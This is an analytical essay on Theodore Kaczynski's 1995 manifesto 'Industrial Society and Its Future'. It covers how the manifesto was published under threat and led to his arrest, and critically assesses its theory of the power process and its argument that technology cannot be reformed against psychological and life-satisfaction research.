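# Theodore Kaczynski's "Industrial Society and Its Future" (1995): doctrine and argument

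## How the manifesto came to be written, printed and traced to its author

*Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), widely known as the Unabomber manifesto, is an essay of about 35,000 words against modern technology. It has 232 numbered paragraphs, 36 notes and a diagram. Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who had been attacking strangers with bombs since 1978, wrote it alone. He used "we" throughout and signed it "FC", which he said stood for "Freedom Club", but no such group existed. He got the essay published by threatening to kill again.

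FC sets out its thesis in the first four paragraphs. It argues that the Industrial Revolution has been a disaster for the human race. Industrialization lengthened lives in the richer countries but made them unfulfilling, and it damaged the natural world (paragraph 1). If "the system", FC's term for industrial society, survives, it will turn people into "engineered products and mere cogs in the social machine", and no reform can prevent that (paragraph 2). The larger the system grows, the more painful its breakdown will be, so it had better break down soon (paragraph 3). FC therefore calls for a revolution, violent or not, against the economic and technological basis of society rather than against governments (paragraph 4).

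Anyone who quotes the text needs an accurate copy, because an early transcription of the newspaper printing garbles some words and omits paragraph 116. The Washington Post ran corrections three days after publishing the manifesto, and its online edition, part of *The Unabomber Trial*, includes them.

### Kaczynski and his victims

Kaczynski was born in Chicago in 1942, entered Harvard at sixteen, earned a doctorate at the University of Michigan and taught mathematics at Berkeley until he resigned in 1969. From 1971 he lived mostly in a small cabin near Lincoln, Montana, without electricity or running water. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted 16 bombs. They killed three people: Hugh Scrutton, who ran a computer rental store in Sacramento, in 1985; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, at his home in New Jersey in 1994; and Gilbert Murray, president of the California Forestry Association,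 in his Sacramento office in April 1995. The bombs injured 23 others, some of them severely. The FBI called the case UNABOM because the early targets were universities and airlines, and the press called the bomber the Unabomber.

### The demand

The bomber explained very little for most of those years. On April 20, 1995, the day after the Oklahoma City bombing, he mailed four letters along with the bomb that killed Murray. One letter went to The New York Times. *Times and The Washington Post Grant Mail Bomber's Demand* (McFadden, 1995) reported that he had a manuscript and wanted it published in the Times, Time or Newsweek. Howard Kurtz's story in the Post the same day quoted more of his wording. If the manuscript was published, the bomber would renounce terrorism, which he defined as acts "intended to cause injury or death to human beings", but he kept the right to sabotage property. If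 nobody published it, he would "start building our next bomb".

The manuscript arrived at the Times, the Post and Penthouse in late June. Leonard Downie, the Post's executive editor, told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that the FBI had called the paper ahead of time and described the likely package (*FBI said it counseled papers on publishing Unabomber's manifesto*, 1995). The Post's mail room staff spotted it within a day, and agents checked it for explosives, took it away and sent back a copy.

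The terms had shifted slightly since April. The Times or the Post had to print the full text within three months, and then a follow-up in each of the next three years. In return, the author would stop trying to kill people. He never promised to stop destroying property, and he threatened more "non-lethal sabotage" if the follow-ups did not appear. Penthouse was the fallback, but if only Penthouse published the text, he would kill one more person. In August, Debra Gersh Hernandez reported in the trade magazine Editor & Publisher that Penthouse's publisher, Bob Guccione, had bought a full-page advertisement in the Times to repeat his offer to print everything. He also offered the author a regular unedited page.

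The evidence on whether the bomber would keep these promises was mixed. Arthur Sulzberger Jr., the publisher of the Times, said that federal and private experts had told him the bomber tended to keep his word. But that same June the bomber had threatened, in a letter to the San Francisco Chronicle, to blow up an airliner at Los Angeles. In a second letter, which reached the Times a day later, he called the threat a hoax.

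### The decision to print

On August 2 both papers ran excerpts of about 3,000 words, which their editors considered newsworthy, and said nothing about the rest. On September 13, according to The Independent, Sulzberger and Post publisher Donald Graham, along with both papers' executive editors, met Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh, who urged them to publish. The full text came out on Tuesday, September 19, a few days before the deadline, as an eight-page insert in the Post.

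Only the Post printed the manifesto, because the Times could print a separate section only for its Sunday edition and neither publisher wanted to give the author a Sunday readership. The two papers split the cost, which the Los Angeles Times, in *Papers Publish Unabomber's Manuscript*, put at $30,000 to $40,000 for 850,000 copies. In a joint statement, the publishers said they had acted "for public safety reasons", and Graham added that neither paper would have run the document on its journalistic merits. They did not promise to print the follow-ups, and said that any further bomb, including one aimed only at property, would count against printing them.

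Sulzberger argued that the papers would have done well if the bomber stopped killing, and would have lost only "the cost of newsprint" if he carried on. This did not address the critics' main concern, which was how publication would affect other people with a grievance and a weapon. Everette Dennis, who ran a media studies center at Columbia University, said that the papers had let a terrorist hold them hostage and that the television networks would be next. Robert Blackmore, a retired journalism professor, called the decision giving in to blackmail, with no guarantee that the demands would not grow.

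The publishers answered that the case was unique. Sulzberger told his staff that newsrooms get threats all the time, call the police and print nothing, but this threat came from someone with a 17-year record of carrying them out. The distinction is fair but uncomfortable, because it means that a writer gets into the paper by having killed people. The columnist John Leo also disputed the critics' case. In *Not Publishing the Unabomber's Manifesto Would Produce Harmful Consequences*, Leo (1996) observed that almost nobody had complained about the August excerpts, and inferred that the critics really objected to the text's length, not to the principle. He has a point about consistency, but editors chose the excerpts for their news value and didn't choose the other 32,000 words that way.

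The other complaint concerned who was really deciding whether to publish. Stephen Isaacs, who taught ethics at Columbia's journalism school, told the Los Angeles Times (*FBI Praises Newspapers for Printing Unabomber's Tract*) that the government had asked the publishers to join in police work. He said newspapers "do not exist to catch murderers". Sulzberger replied that the government had never ordered anything. George Grotz, an FBI spokesman, described the bureau's part to the Reporters Committee as third-party counseling. He said that the documents belonged to the papers and that the government recommended publication, but the Post had to decide.

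Retired agents remember the bureau pressing harder for publication. According to the Society of Former Special Agents of the FBI's *Teamwork in the UNABOMB Case*, the investigators agreed that publishing would be a tactical move because somebody might recognize the writing. They took the idea to Freeh and then to Reno, and needed three meetings to win over "very reluctant" editors. The FBI's own case history also describes Freeh and Reno approving the task force's recommendation in the hope that a reader could identify the author. These accounts are consistent with Sulzberger's, since the agents describe persuading the editors, not ordering them to publish. But they suggest that the bureau did more than "counseling" implies, and that the investigators' main reason for publishing was not the one in the publishers' statement. Jim Freeman, the head of the task force, said as much in public on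 the day the insert appeared.

John Seigenthaler, a former newspaper publisher, was disappointed by the decision to publish but stood by the editors. He doubted that they would have printed the text merely to help catch a killer and said that this reason would not have been enough for him, though publication did lead to Kaczynski's capture.

### Recognition and arrest

The investigation had few other promising leads. The FBI had no good suspect despite a task force of about 80 agents, a $1 million reward and more than 20,000 calls from the public. It was looking for a man in his early forties in Northern California, but Kaczynski was 53 and living in Montana.

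Kaczynski's sister-in-law, Linda Patrik, suspected him first. His brother David later said that she raised the idea in the summer of 1995 because of press reports, and that he didn't believe it. After the full text was published, the couple read it online at a college library. Online access helped the investigation because the Washington Post insert had limited reach, with fewer than 20 copies of the paper reaching the Bay Area and Sacramento on a normal day. David recognized arguments he had heard from Ted for years, as well as turns of phrase such as the sneer at philosophers who are not "cool-headed logicians" (paragraph 18). The couple spent weeks comparing the essay with old family letters, and David then approached the FBI through intermediaries.

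The bureau made the same comparison. The matches included the proverb "you can't eat your cake and have it too" (paragraph 185), which most people say the other way round. A judge granted a search warrant based largely on the linguistic evidence, and agents arrested Kaczynski at his cabin on April 3, 1996. He pleaded guilty in January 1998, was sentenced to life in prison without parole, and died in custody in 2023.

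Printing the text under threat led to the arrest, and the steps between the two are unusually well documented. It is less clear whether the whole text was needed. Patrik suspected Kaczynski before it appeared, and the August excerpts were already in circulation, but the full version provided enough writing to persuade his reluctant brother and then a judge.

We can learn very little from the case about whether the bomber would have kept his promise to stop killing. No bomb went off in the six and a half months between publication and his arrest, but he had also set off no bombs for six years, from 1987 to 1993, when nobody had printed anything for him. The agents who searched his cabin also found a finished bomb. One episode can't settle the argument about copycats either, since a copycat might appear years later or never say where the idea came from. The 1976 precedent that Kurtz found doesn't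 help. Four newspapers printed a statement by Croatian nationalists who had hijacked an airliner, but the hijackers surrendered only after the authorities gave them an ultimatum.

Identifying Kaczynski from the manifesto also took a lot of luck, which an editor facing a similar demand should take into account. He had an odd, consistent prose style, had written long letters to his family, and had a brother who was willing to turn him in. Readers would have had much less to recognize if he had written in slogans.

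### "We've had to kill people"

FC explains the bombs as a way of getting read. In paragraph 96, he grants that freedom of the press is a useful check on politicians, but argues that it does little for an ordinary person with something to say. Anyone with a little money can print a pamphlet or post it on the Internet, but the mass media's output will swamp it. He says a publisher would probably have rejected the essay if he had done nothing violent. Even if it had been published, few people would have read it, and most of them would soon have forgotten it. To make a lasting impression on the public, he concludes, "we've had to kill people."

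The prediction about readers is plausible enough. Kirkpatrick Sale, himself a critic of industrial technology, called the essay "a woodenly written term paper" in his review for The Nation. But the paragraph's explanation of why three people died doesn't fit the dates, because the bombings began 17 years before the demand for publication. Sean Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, quotes a journal entry from April 1971 in which Kaczynski calls his motive "simply personal revenge" and adds that he does not expect to accomplish anything by it. He seems to have decided only later that he wanted a hearing.

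Prosecutors used that entry to argue that the ideology was a cover for hatred, while Kaczynski's lawyers, over his furious objections, wanted to present his beliefs as symptoms of schizophrenia. On either view, the essay would explain little about the crimes. Fleming, a political theorist at the University of Nottingham, rejects both. The same 1971 entry also says that Kaczynski wants revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment" and is moved by hatred of what is happening to freedom, so the personal grudge was already political. His ideas are also needed to explain why he attacked scientists and executives rather than people he knew and resented. Fleming finds good evidence of depression, anxiety and insomnia but little evidence of psychosis. On this reading, Kaczynski's beliefs were sincere and roughly as sane as those of other radicals, though that does not justify them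 or what he did.

### Where the ideas came from

Early commentators had little to go on but the text, so they guessed at Kaczynski's sources from resemblances to other writing. They took him for a radical environmentalist, a green anarchist, even an heir of the German right. Fleming instead used the papers that the FBI had taken from the cabin, including journals, drafts and unpublished essays. Copies survive at the University of Michigan with Kaczynski's prison letters, in a collection that opened to researchers in 2000. He also used a second collection, opened only in 2021, which was donated by James Fitzgerald, a forensic linguist who had worked on the case for the FBI. With these papers, Fleming could investigate what Kaczynski had read and when, rather than rely on resemblances.

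Most of the manifesto's ideas come from three writers. Its critique of technology comes mainly from Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist who held that modern technique develops by its own logic. The British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman are the sources for the power process, a need to pursue and reach goals by effort, and for surrogate activities, the artificial goals that stand in for real ones. Fleming reached this conclusion in a 2021 study that drew on notes Kaczynski had left out of the published essay, and UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) brought it to a wider audience. "Oversocialization", FC's term for absorbing society's rules so fully that even forbidden thoughts bring guilt, appears to come from a fourth writer, the French biologist René Dubos, though Fleming is more tentative about this source.

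Fleming also rules out several possible influences. Kaczynski had not heard of John Zerzan, the best-known anarchist critic of civilization, or Arne Naess, the founder of deep ecology, until after his arrest, and nothing in the archive connects him with Oswald Spengler or the other German conservatives. Part of this rests on what Kaczynski wrote from prison, when he had reasons to distance himself from rival movements, so it deserves a little less weight than the journals and drafts from before 1996. Fleming traces only one core concept, "wild nature", to an environmentalist source, the historian Roderick Nash. Kaczynski was already concerned with wildness in February 1969, when he wrote to The Wilderness Society to complain that managed wilderness would not really be wild.

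## The power process and surrogate activities, and what psychology says about them

Kaczynski bases his case against industrial society on the theory that people need what he calls the power process. It has four elements: having a goal, making an effort, attaining the goal, and autonomy (paragraph 33). He says everyone needs goals that take effort and needs to reach at least some of them. Autonomy means pursuing a goal on one's own initiative and under one's own control, though he allows that some people can do without it.

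FC argues that people need more than power. It imagines a man who can get anything by wishing for it (paragraph 34). He has a lot of fun at first, then becomes bored and demoralized, and may end up clinically depressed. FC thinks history supports this, because secure, leisured aristocracies tended to become decadent while those that had to fight for their position did not. It says constant failure also leads to defeatism, low self-esteem or depression (paragraph 36). FC concludes that people need goals that are hard enough to demand effort but easy enough to reach reasonably often.

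People can exercise autonomy as part of a small group. If half a dozen people agree on a goal and achieve it together, all of them go through the power process. People working under rigid orders do not, and neither do voters in a group so large that no single vote matters (paragraph 42). FC adds in note 5 that most people are natural followers, but that even they want some influence over their leaders.

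### Three groups of drives

Kaczynski divides human drives into those that can be satisfied with minimal effort, those that take serious effort, and those that cannot be satisfied whatever a person does (paragraph 59). The power process consists of satisfying drives of the second kind, and he argues that industrial society leaves people with too few of them.

Kaczynski argues that food and shelter used to take serious effort but now take only a job, and that most jobs below the top demand little besides obedience (paragraph 61). People also have less control over their own security. A hunter can fight a fierce animal or travel in search of food, but an individual today can do almost nothing about a badly run nuclear plant or pesticide in the food supply (paragraphs 67–70). Society also frustrates many passing impulses, such as the urge to fight when angry or to drive through a red light when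 in a hurry (paragraph 71). Sex, love and status still take some effort, but for most people not enough (paragraph 62). Advertisers fill part of the gap by creating wants that people must work hard to pay for, and surrogate activities fill more of it (paragraph 63).

In a later essay, *The Truth about Primitive Life*, Kaczynski disputed the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins's estimate that hunter-gatherers worked three to five hours a day. According to Lagarde's philosophy master's thesis, he objected that the estimate left out food preparation. He thought that raising a family off the land would take at least forty hours a week, even in the most fertile regions. That supports his claim that subsistence is hard work, but forty hours is also an ordinary working week. If hunters and office clerks work the same hours, the theory has to depend mostly on who controls the work.

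When people can't go through the power process, Kaczynski expects boredom, depression, anxiety, hostility, child abuse, eating disorders and many other problems (paragraph 44). He also considers leftism partly a symptom (paragraph 58). In note 6, he argues that a lack of demanding goals leads to boredom and eventually depression, while failure leads to frustration, anger and aggression. He bases the first of these claims on a "common-sense understanding of human nature" and says that others have been shown to be true, without saying by whom.

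The symptoms are so varied that almost any unhappiness fits the theory, and note 12 makes it harder still to refute. Kaczynski concedes there that purposelessness has become less of a problem over the previous 15 years, because people feel less secure and the search for security gives them a goal, but he counts their frustration at not finding security as damage. He doesn't treat contented people as evidence against the theory either, attributing their contentment to a weak drive for power, an unusual appetite for status, or identification with a powerful organization (paragraphs 78–83).

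### Crowding, rapid change and the frontier

FC accepts that more familiar causes, including crowding, isolation from nature, rapid change and the breakdown of families and villages, contribute to modern distress (paragraphs 46–47), but denies that they are enough to explain it. He says that some pre-industrial cities were very crowded without producing as much psychological trouble, and that rural America has the same problems as the cities in a milder form (paragraph 54).

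His main example is the nineteenth-century American frontier. Settlers left their relatives behind, and some families chose to live miles from any neighbor. A man born in a log cabin beyond the reach of the law might, by old age, be working a regular job in an orderly town. This was a deeper change than most people now go through, yet the settlers "do not seem to have developed problems as a result" (paragraph 55). FC's explanation is that settlers felt they were creating the change themselves, while modern people feel that others impose it on them (paragraph 57).

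The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. No survey of frontier families' mental health allows a comparison with 1995, so FC relies on the "optimistic and self-confident tone" of the period. The settlers had also chosen to go, so they were hardly typical. American Indians would have made a better test, since the same frontier forced change on them, but FC leaves them out. Their suffering would fit the theory, but dispossession, disease and war could explain it just as well.

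### The test for a surrogate activity

A surrogate activity is one that people take up mainly to have something to work towards. FC offers a rule of thumb (paragraph 39) for recognizing one when a person devotes much time and energy to some goal. If he had to spend that time and energy on his biological needs instead, and this work used his mind and body in a varied and interesting way, would he feel seriously deprived because he had not reached the goal? If not, his pursuit of it is a surrogate activity.

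FC's example of a surrogate activity is the marine biology of Emperor Hirohito of Japan, who became distinguished in the field. FC is "pretty certain" that if Hirohito had had to do interesting non-scientific work to stay alive, he would not have minded his ignorance of marine animals. FC does not count love as a surrogate activity, because most people would feel deprived without it even if the rest of their lives went well.

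Kaczynski considers scientific research a surrogate activity, and he gives it six paragraphs (87–92) because he sees scientists' work as one of the forces driving technology forward. He rejects curiosity as their main motive because their problems are too specialized. Only a chemist cares about isopropyltrimethylmethane, he says, and if the chemist had become an insurance broker he would have cared about insurance instead. He also doubts that scientists mainly want to benefit humanity, since some fields have no bearing on human welfare and researchers in dangerous fields are as enthusiastic as those who develop vaccines. His example is the physicist Edward Teller, who championed nuclear power but had also helped to build the hydrogen bomb. He concludes that scientists are mainly motivated by the power process, with a problem as the goal, research as the effort and a solution as the attainment,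 though he admits that money and status play a part.

The insurance broker example proves less than FC thinks. A man can really love his wife even though he wouldn't miss her if they had never met. Likewise, an interest isn't artificial just because it depends on the turns a person's life has taken. Whether someone would miss a goal also depends on how broadly the goal is described. Hirohito might not have missed marine anatomy, but he might well have missed trying to understand the living world. FC describes love broadly and science narrowly, which settles the answers in advance. FC's examples of useless research are also odd. Moen (2019), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, points out that archaeology matters for understanding the societies that Kaczynski wanted to bring back.

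The manifesto is also inconsistent about which goals are real. Paragraph 64 lists status and revenge as real goals, along with physical necessities, sex and love. But paragraph 38 treats the goals of aristocrats who competed for status through displays of wealth as artificial, and paragraph 40 counts climbing the corporate ladder as a surrogate activity. Kaczynski could reply that motives are often mixed, as he acknowledges, or that only an excessive pursuit of status is artificial. The second reply would require a way to decide how much status a person really needs, which his test doesn't provide. Kaczynski had named revenge as his own motive in his 1971 journal, so by his classification the bombings served a real goal, while the research of the scientists he attacked was a surrogate activity.

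Even a clear test would be hard to apply, because it depends on how people would feel in lives they have never led. The test also makes the imagined life attractive by requiring that the work of staying alive be varied and interesting. In the essay that Lagarde quotes, Kaczynski calls preparing wild food "very often a pain in the neck", so a chemist who spent his afternoons cleaning roots might miss the laboratory. Asking scientists about their motives wouldn't settle the matter either. FC predicts that most would rank fulfillment above money and prestige (paragraph 40). They may, but that wouldn't rule out curiosity as a motive, because curious people find it fulfilling to satisfy their curiosity.

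### Experiments on control

The best-known experiments on control come from Martin Seligman, whom Fleming identified as one of the sources for the power process. In *From helplessness to controllability*, Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) describe the original work and explain why they now think the original theory was backwards.

In 1967 Seligman and Steven Maier gave some dogs electric shocks that the dogs could stop by pressing a panel. They paired each of these dogs with another that received the same shocks, which ended only when its partner pressed the panel. A third group received no shocks. Later, all the dogs were put in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks learned to escape as well as those that had never been shocked, but their partners failed to learn. Since both groups had received identical shocks,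 only control could explain the difference. Dogs that learned to stop shocks before receiving inescapable ones did not become passive, which the researchers called immunization.

Maier and Seligman concluded that the passive dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference. They named this learned helplessness, and the idea closely resembles what FC says about drives that people can never satisfy. They also predicted a similar effect from food that arrived regardless of what an animal did, which would fit FC's example of the bored aristocrat.

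Later work on rats reversed the explanation, finding that passivity is an unlearned response to prolonged shock and that what animals learn is control. The shock causes passivity by strongly activating serotonin cells in the brainstem. When an animal has control, its prefrontal cortex detects that its actions work and quiets those cells.

If hardship does the damage and control protects against it, there is much less reason to expect, as FC does, that a lack of control will harm people who live in safety and comfort. However, Baratta and colleagues suggest that someone who experiences only positive events may never become immunized against adversity. This is about as close as this research comes to supporting FC's idea that an easy life is bad for people.

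The effects are also narrower than FC would need to support its argument. The passivity lasted only two or three days, although rats that learned control in adolescence were still protected as adults, 56 days later. Control made no difference to the animals' stress hormones or to their reduced preference for sugar water. It protected female rats only when the researchers changed which brain circuit the rats used to learn the escape response.

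Experiments with people show something similar on a small scale. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* (2021), participants who had repeatedly heard sounds they could not control made less effort to avoid a new unpleasant one, and they recovered when a later task gave them control. Unpleasant and neutral tones did not differ significantly in their effect on behavior, so it is unclear how much the unpleasantness mattered. The review *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (2025) emphasizes that individuals can give up even when control is still possible, because they no longer perceive it. This fits FC's remark that feeling secure depends less on objective safety than on confidence in one's ability to take care of oneself (paragraph 68). But if perception matters this much, some people could improve their lives without any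 change in society. Baratta and colleagues recommend therapy that helps people work out what their actions can change.

### Autonomy at work

Research on ordinary working life bears more directly on FC's complaint that employees spend their days following orders. Self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began developing in the 1970s, holds that people need autonomy, competence and close relationships. Competence resembles FC's effort and attainment, and both theories include autonomy but define it differently. For Deci and Ryan, people act autonomously when they endorse what they are doing, which an employee can do while carrying out someone else's plan. FC requires people to direct the effort themselves. The theories also differ on surrogate activities. Deci and Ryan treat doing something for its own sake as a model of healthy motivation, whereas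 FC says that only an external goal can fully satisfy the need for the power process (paragraph 64).

Studies of job control give Kaczynski some support. The Whitehall studies, which followed British civil servants for many years, linked low control at work with more heart disease. They cannot fully separate control from the other differences between senior and junior staff, but the link is what his theory would predict. However, these people all worked in the same kind of large bureaucracy. If control varies so much there, an industrial society can presumably give people more of it, which is a problem for his argument.

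His answer is that such opportunities don't count for people who need autonomy. If society provides the opportunity, it "still has them on a leash" (paragraph 76). Moen objects that, by this standard, nothing industrial society offers could satisfy these people. He misreads the passage as being about the freedom to live in the wild, which FC discusses in paragraph 73, where it says that very little wild country is left. But his objection applies equally to what paragraph 76 does discuss. If more control at work can never count as a real gain, no study of working life could show that reform helps.

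### Satisfaction outside industrial society

FC writes that there is "good reason to believe" that primitive people were less stressed and more satisfied than modern ones (paragraph 45), but he cites no evidence. Nobody can survey the distant past, and rates of depression are hard to compare even over a century, because doctors have changed what they count as depression and people have become more willing to report it. Researchers have instead questioned people who live largely outside the industrial economy today.

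The largest of these surveys, *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,966 people at 19 sites who live mainly by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. They rated their life satisfaction at 6.8 out of 10 on average, and four sites averaged more than 8, although most of the 19 sites had estimated incomes below $1,000 a person a year. By contrast, in the Gallup World Poll data in the 2022 *World Happiness Report*, no country with economic output below $4,500 a person averaged above 5.5, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7.

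So people can be very satisfied without industrial wealth, as FC maintains. The contrast with poor countries comes partly from the wording of the questions. Gallup asks people to place their lives on an imaginary ladder, which produces lower scores than asking how satisfied they are. In the most recent comparison, the difference was a full point.

The differences among the sites are harder for Kaczynski to explain. All 19 communities depend heavily on nature for their living, so they should all offer the practical, necessary effort that he thinks modern people lack, but their average life satisfaction ranged from 5.1 to above 8. Galbraith and colleagues found that the village people lived in explained much more of the variation than their individual wealth did. They suggest that social support, trust and contact with nature may account for the high scores, and hardship and oppression for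 the low ones. They did not test whether effort or control affected the scores.

They also discuss the Easterlin paradox, the finding that satisfaction within a country does not consistently rise as its economy grows. This challenges the expectation that growth makes people happier, but it doesn't show that satisfaction falls as industry advances, which FC's argument requires.

Hunter-gatherers are closer to the people he had in mind. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* (Frackowiak, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues, 2020) compared 145 Hadza from northern Tanzania with 156 people from a provincial Polish town. The Hadza were much happier, by about one and a quarter standard deviations. Happiness declined after about age 40 among the Poles but not among the Hadza. FC would have expected this, since he argues that people who have used their bodies for practical purposes find it easier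 to accept old age (paragraph 75). Frackowiak and colleagues offer another explanation, that traditional societies hold old people in higher regard.

The study has weaknesses. The researchers recruited the Hadza by snowball sampling, in which participants lead researchers to other participants, and some of the questions did not work the same way in both groups. Its comparison with published results from twelve other populations also gives FC less support. The Hadza averaged 5.83 out of 7, against 5.68 for a Mexican sample, 5.62 for an American one and 4.02 for a Russian one. The industrial samples differ from one another far more than the Hadza differ from the Americans, so industrialization can't explain most of the variation.

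Other Indigenous peoples report less happiness. *Happy just because*, a study of 474 adults among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, the Baka of Cameroon and the Punan of Borneo, found satisfaction only slightly above neutral. Participants gave reasons mostly when they were dissatisfied, and health was the most prominent reason overall. FC grants that primitive people were powerless against disease but says they could accept it stoically because it was nobody's fault (paragraph 69). The answers suggest that illness still weighs on people. Moen asks why stoicism can't take the harm out of modern dangers if it can do so for disease. FC's reply is that other people impose modern dangers on us. That may explain why these dangers cause more anger, but it doesn't make them worse than losing a child to an infection.

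The research supports FC's claims that control matters and that people benefit from effort that gets results. It does not show that industrial society is the main cause of distress. The most satisfied small-scale communities score about as well as the richest countries, and people in industrial societies differ widely in both control and happiness.

### If most people were satisfied

Kaczynski writes in paragraph 86 that he would oppose industrial society even if most people in it were well satisfied. Among other reasons, he considers it "demeaning" to fulfill the need for the power process through surrogate activities or by identifying with an organization. Evidence that people are content therefore cannot refute his case, though evidence that they are miserable can strengthen it.

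This position is coherent. Most people think that slavery would be wrong even if the slaves were content, and FC says that he sneers at people who are content with servitude (paragraph 78). But he needs to explain why a satisfied chemist is comparable to a contented slave, and he doesn't. Moen complains that Kaczynski never makes his ethical standards explicit. That is a little unfair, since Kaczynski does state one in paragraph 86, though only in a single sentence and without defending it.

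The standard also depends on a distinction between real and surrogate goals that FC never draws consistently. On his list, taking revenge is a real goal and studying marine animals is not. A reader who doesn't accept that ranking has no reason to think Hirohito demeaned himself.

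## Why the manifesto says technology cannot be reformed, and whether the argument holds

Kaczynski also objects to industrial society because he thinks it takes away people's freedom and no reform can restore it. He defines freedom unusually, as going through the power process with real goals and without interference or supervision, especially from large organizations (paragraph 94). In his view, a free person controls, alone or in a small group, the life-and-death matters of his existence: food, clothing, shelter and defense. A person is not free if anyone else has power over him, however kindly they use it.

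On this definition, Kaczynski argues, laws and legal rights affect people's freedom less than their society's technology and economy do (paragraph 95). Kings ruled most of the Indian nations of New England, and dictators ran many Italian Renaissance cities, but he has the impression that people there were freer than modern Americans, partly because their rulers had no organized police, surveillance cameras or files on ordinary citizens. In note 16 he quotes the historian Roger Lane on Massachusetts, where 81 percent of people lived in the countryside in 1835, and farmers and artisans set their own hours. By 1900 some 76 percent lived in towns, and factory workers kept fixed hours.

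Kaczynski is right that a right on paper differs from real control over one's life, but his comparison leaves out the roughly two million Americans who were enslaved in 1830. By his own definition, a master takes away freedom as surely as a corporation does. Divided Germany also counts against ranking technology above government as an influence on freedom. The East had somewhat less advanced technology than the West but far more informers and secret files, both of which he lists as threats to freedom.

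### The argument in outline

The case against reform runs from paragraph 99 to paragraph 135. It comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Since at least the Industrial Revolution, technology has strengthened large organizations at the expense of individual freedom and local autonomy.
2. Small changes to a long-term trend do not last, and changes large enough to last transform the whole society in ways nobody can foresee.
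3. Industrial production needs large organizations that regulate people closely, whoever governs.
4. The parts of modern technology depend on one another, so nobody can keep the good parts and discard the bad.
5. Each advance looks beneficial by itself, and once people depend on it they cannot go back.
6. Therefore no reform can permanently reconcile freedom with modern technology.

### The principles of history

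Kaczynski offers five principles about history (paragraphs 99–106). The first is that a small change to a long-term trend almost never lasts. His example is a campaign against corruption, in which the reformers sooner or later relax and the corruption returns. The second is that a change big enough to last alters the whole society, and the third is that nobody can predict the results of such a change. The fourth is that nobody can design a new society on paper and expect it to work as planned. From these four he concludes the fifth, that people do not rationally choose the form of their society.

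Kaczynski calls this first principle "almost a tautology", because a trend that small changes could divert would not be a long-term trend at all (paragraph 101). But the principle can't be used to identify which historical tendencies are trends of that kind. His argument therefore depends on his historical claim about technology and freedom, which he asserts in a single sentence (paragraph 111). Even if that claim is true of the last two centuries, the trend could still stop.

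Kaczynski also gives no way to tell a small change from a large one except by what happened afterwards. A reform that fades counts as small, and one that lasts counts as either large or a push in the direction society was already going. He puts the American Revolution in the group that pushed society the way it was already going. His evidence is that Britain and its other colonies settled mainly by British people also became representative democracies (paragraph 109). This is a proper test because it compares a place that had a revolution with places that didn't, but he makes no such comparison for any attempt to control technology.

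The principle that nobody can foresee the results of large changes is also hard to reconcile with Kaczynski's forecasts. He calls it "overwhelmingly probable" that scientists will make great advances in controlling behavior (paragraph 158). He could reply that he is extending a trend, and that trends are the predictable part of history. But he also says that technical progress keeps causing large changes with unpredictable effects (paragraph 170), so the trend consists of events whose results he says nobody can predict.

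Kaczynski admits that his principles are rules of thumb with exceptions (paragraph 110), and at first he concludes only that successful reform is "highly improbable" (paragraph 113). By paragraph 140 he hopes to have convinced the reader that the system cannot be reformed. This stronger claim depends on the more specific arguments in between.

### Regulation and the one-millionth share

FC argues that workers have to do what they are told or production would fall into chaos, and that officials have to follow rigid rules or the public would complain of unfairness (paragraph 114). Production depends on very large numbers of people, so somebody has to make decisions for all of them. When a decision affects a million people, each has on average a one-millionth share in making it (paragraph 117). FC says local government can't fix this, because towns depend on highways, power networks and hospitals,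 and pesticide used near a creek can contaminate water hundreds of miles downstream (paragraph 118). FC also calls efforts to improve jobs "no better than a joke", because the employer still chooses the goal, as at a company that let each worker assemble a whole catalogue instead of one section (paragraph 120).

Kaczynski blames technology for this, not any political system. The Post's printing lacks the sentence in paragraph 119 saying that neither capitalism nor socialism is to blame, but Kaczynski (2010) restored it in *Technological Slavery*. Note 18 quotes the writer L. Sprague de Camp, who observed that bank clerks in Chicago, Tokyo and Moscow live far more like one another than like anyone who lived a thousand years ago.

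Some anarchists think this puts too little blame on capitalism. *What is to blame for our suffering?* (Lagarde, 2022) describes Murray Bookchin's objection that people who blame technology as such lose sight of the social relations particular to capitalism. Bookchin was criticizing people who reject civilization altogether, and although FC doesn't, the objection still applies. Germany and the United States have much the same technology, for example, but according to the OECD, Germans worked about 1,340 hours each in 2023 and Americans about 1,800. Some of what FC calls technical necessity must therefore be a matter of law, bargaining or custom.

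The arithmetic about the million people is correct, but it gives only an average. Small groups that care a great deal about a decision often organize and get far more than their share of influence. Still, FC is right that most people have almost no say in most of the large decisions that affect them, and it is hard to see how any industrial country could change that. If freedom requires what FC says it does, this argument alone nearly establishes the conclusion. But that is largely because of how FC defines freedom, and reform can still bring shorter hours, more privacy or cleaner water to readers who want them.

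### Medicine and the "bad" parts

Kaczynski uses medicine to argue that people can't pick and choose among technologies. Medical progress depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and advanced treatments require equipment that only a rich economy can pay for (paragraph 121). This is true, but it doesn't follow that a society that wants modern medicine must accept every product of chemistry. Refiners took the lead out of gasoline, for example, and people kept their cars. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

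Kaczynski adds that medicine would cause harm even if people could have it without the rest of modern technology. Insulin allows people with a genetic tendency to diabetes to survive and have children, so he argues that the genes will spread and "the only solution" will be eugenics or genetic engineering (paragraph 122). He says a code of medical ethics would not help, because whoever wrote it would be imposing their values on everyone else's genes (paragraph 124). But the spread of these genes would not make eugenics or genetic engineering necessary, because people with diabetes can keep taking insulin as long as it works. They would still depend on the factories that make it, and the manifesto's best argument is about dependence.

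### How optional tools become compulsory

FC compares technology and freedom to a strong neighbor and a weak one (paragraph 125). The strong neighbor demands a piece of the weak one's land, then offers to settle for half of what he asked. After enough of these compromises, he has all of the weak neighbor's land.

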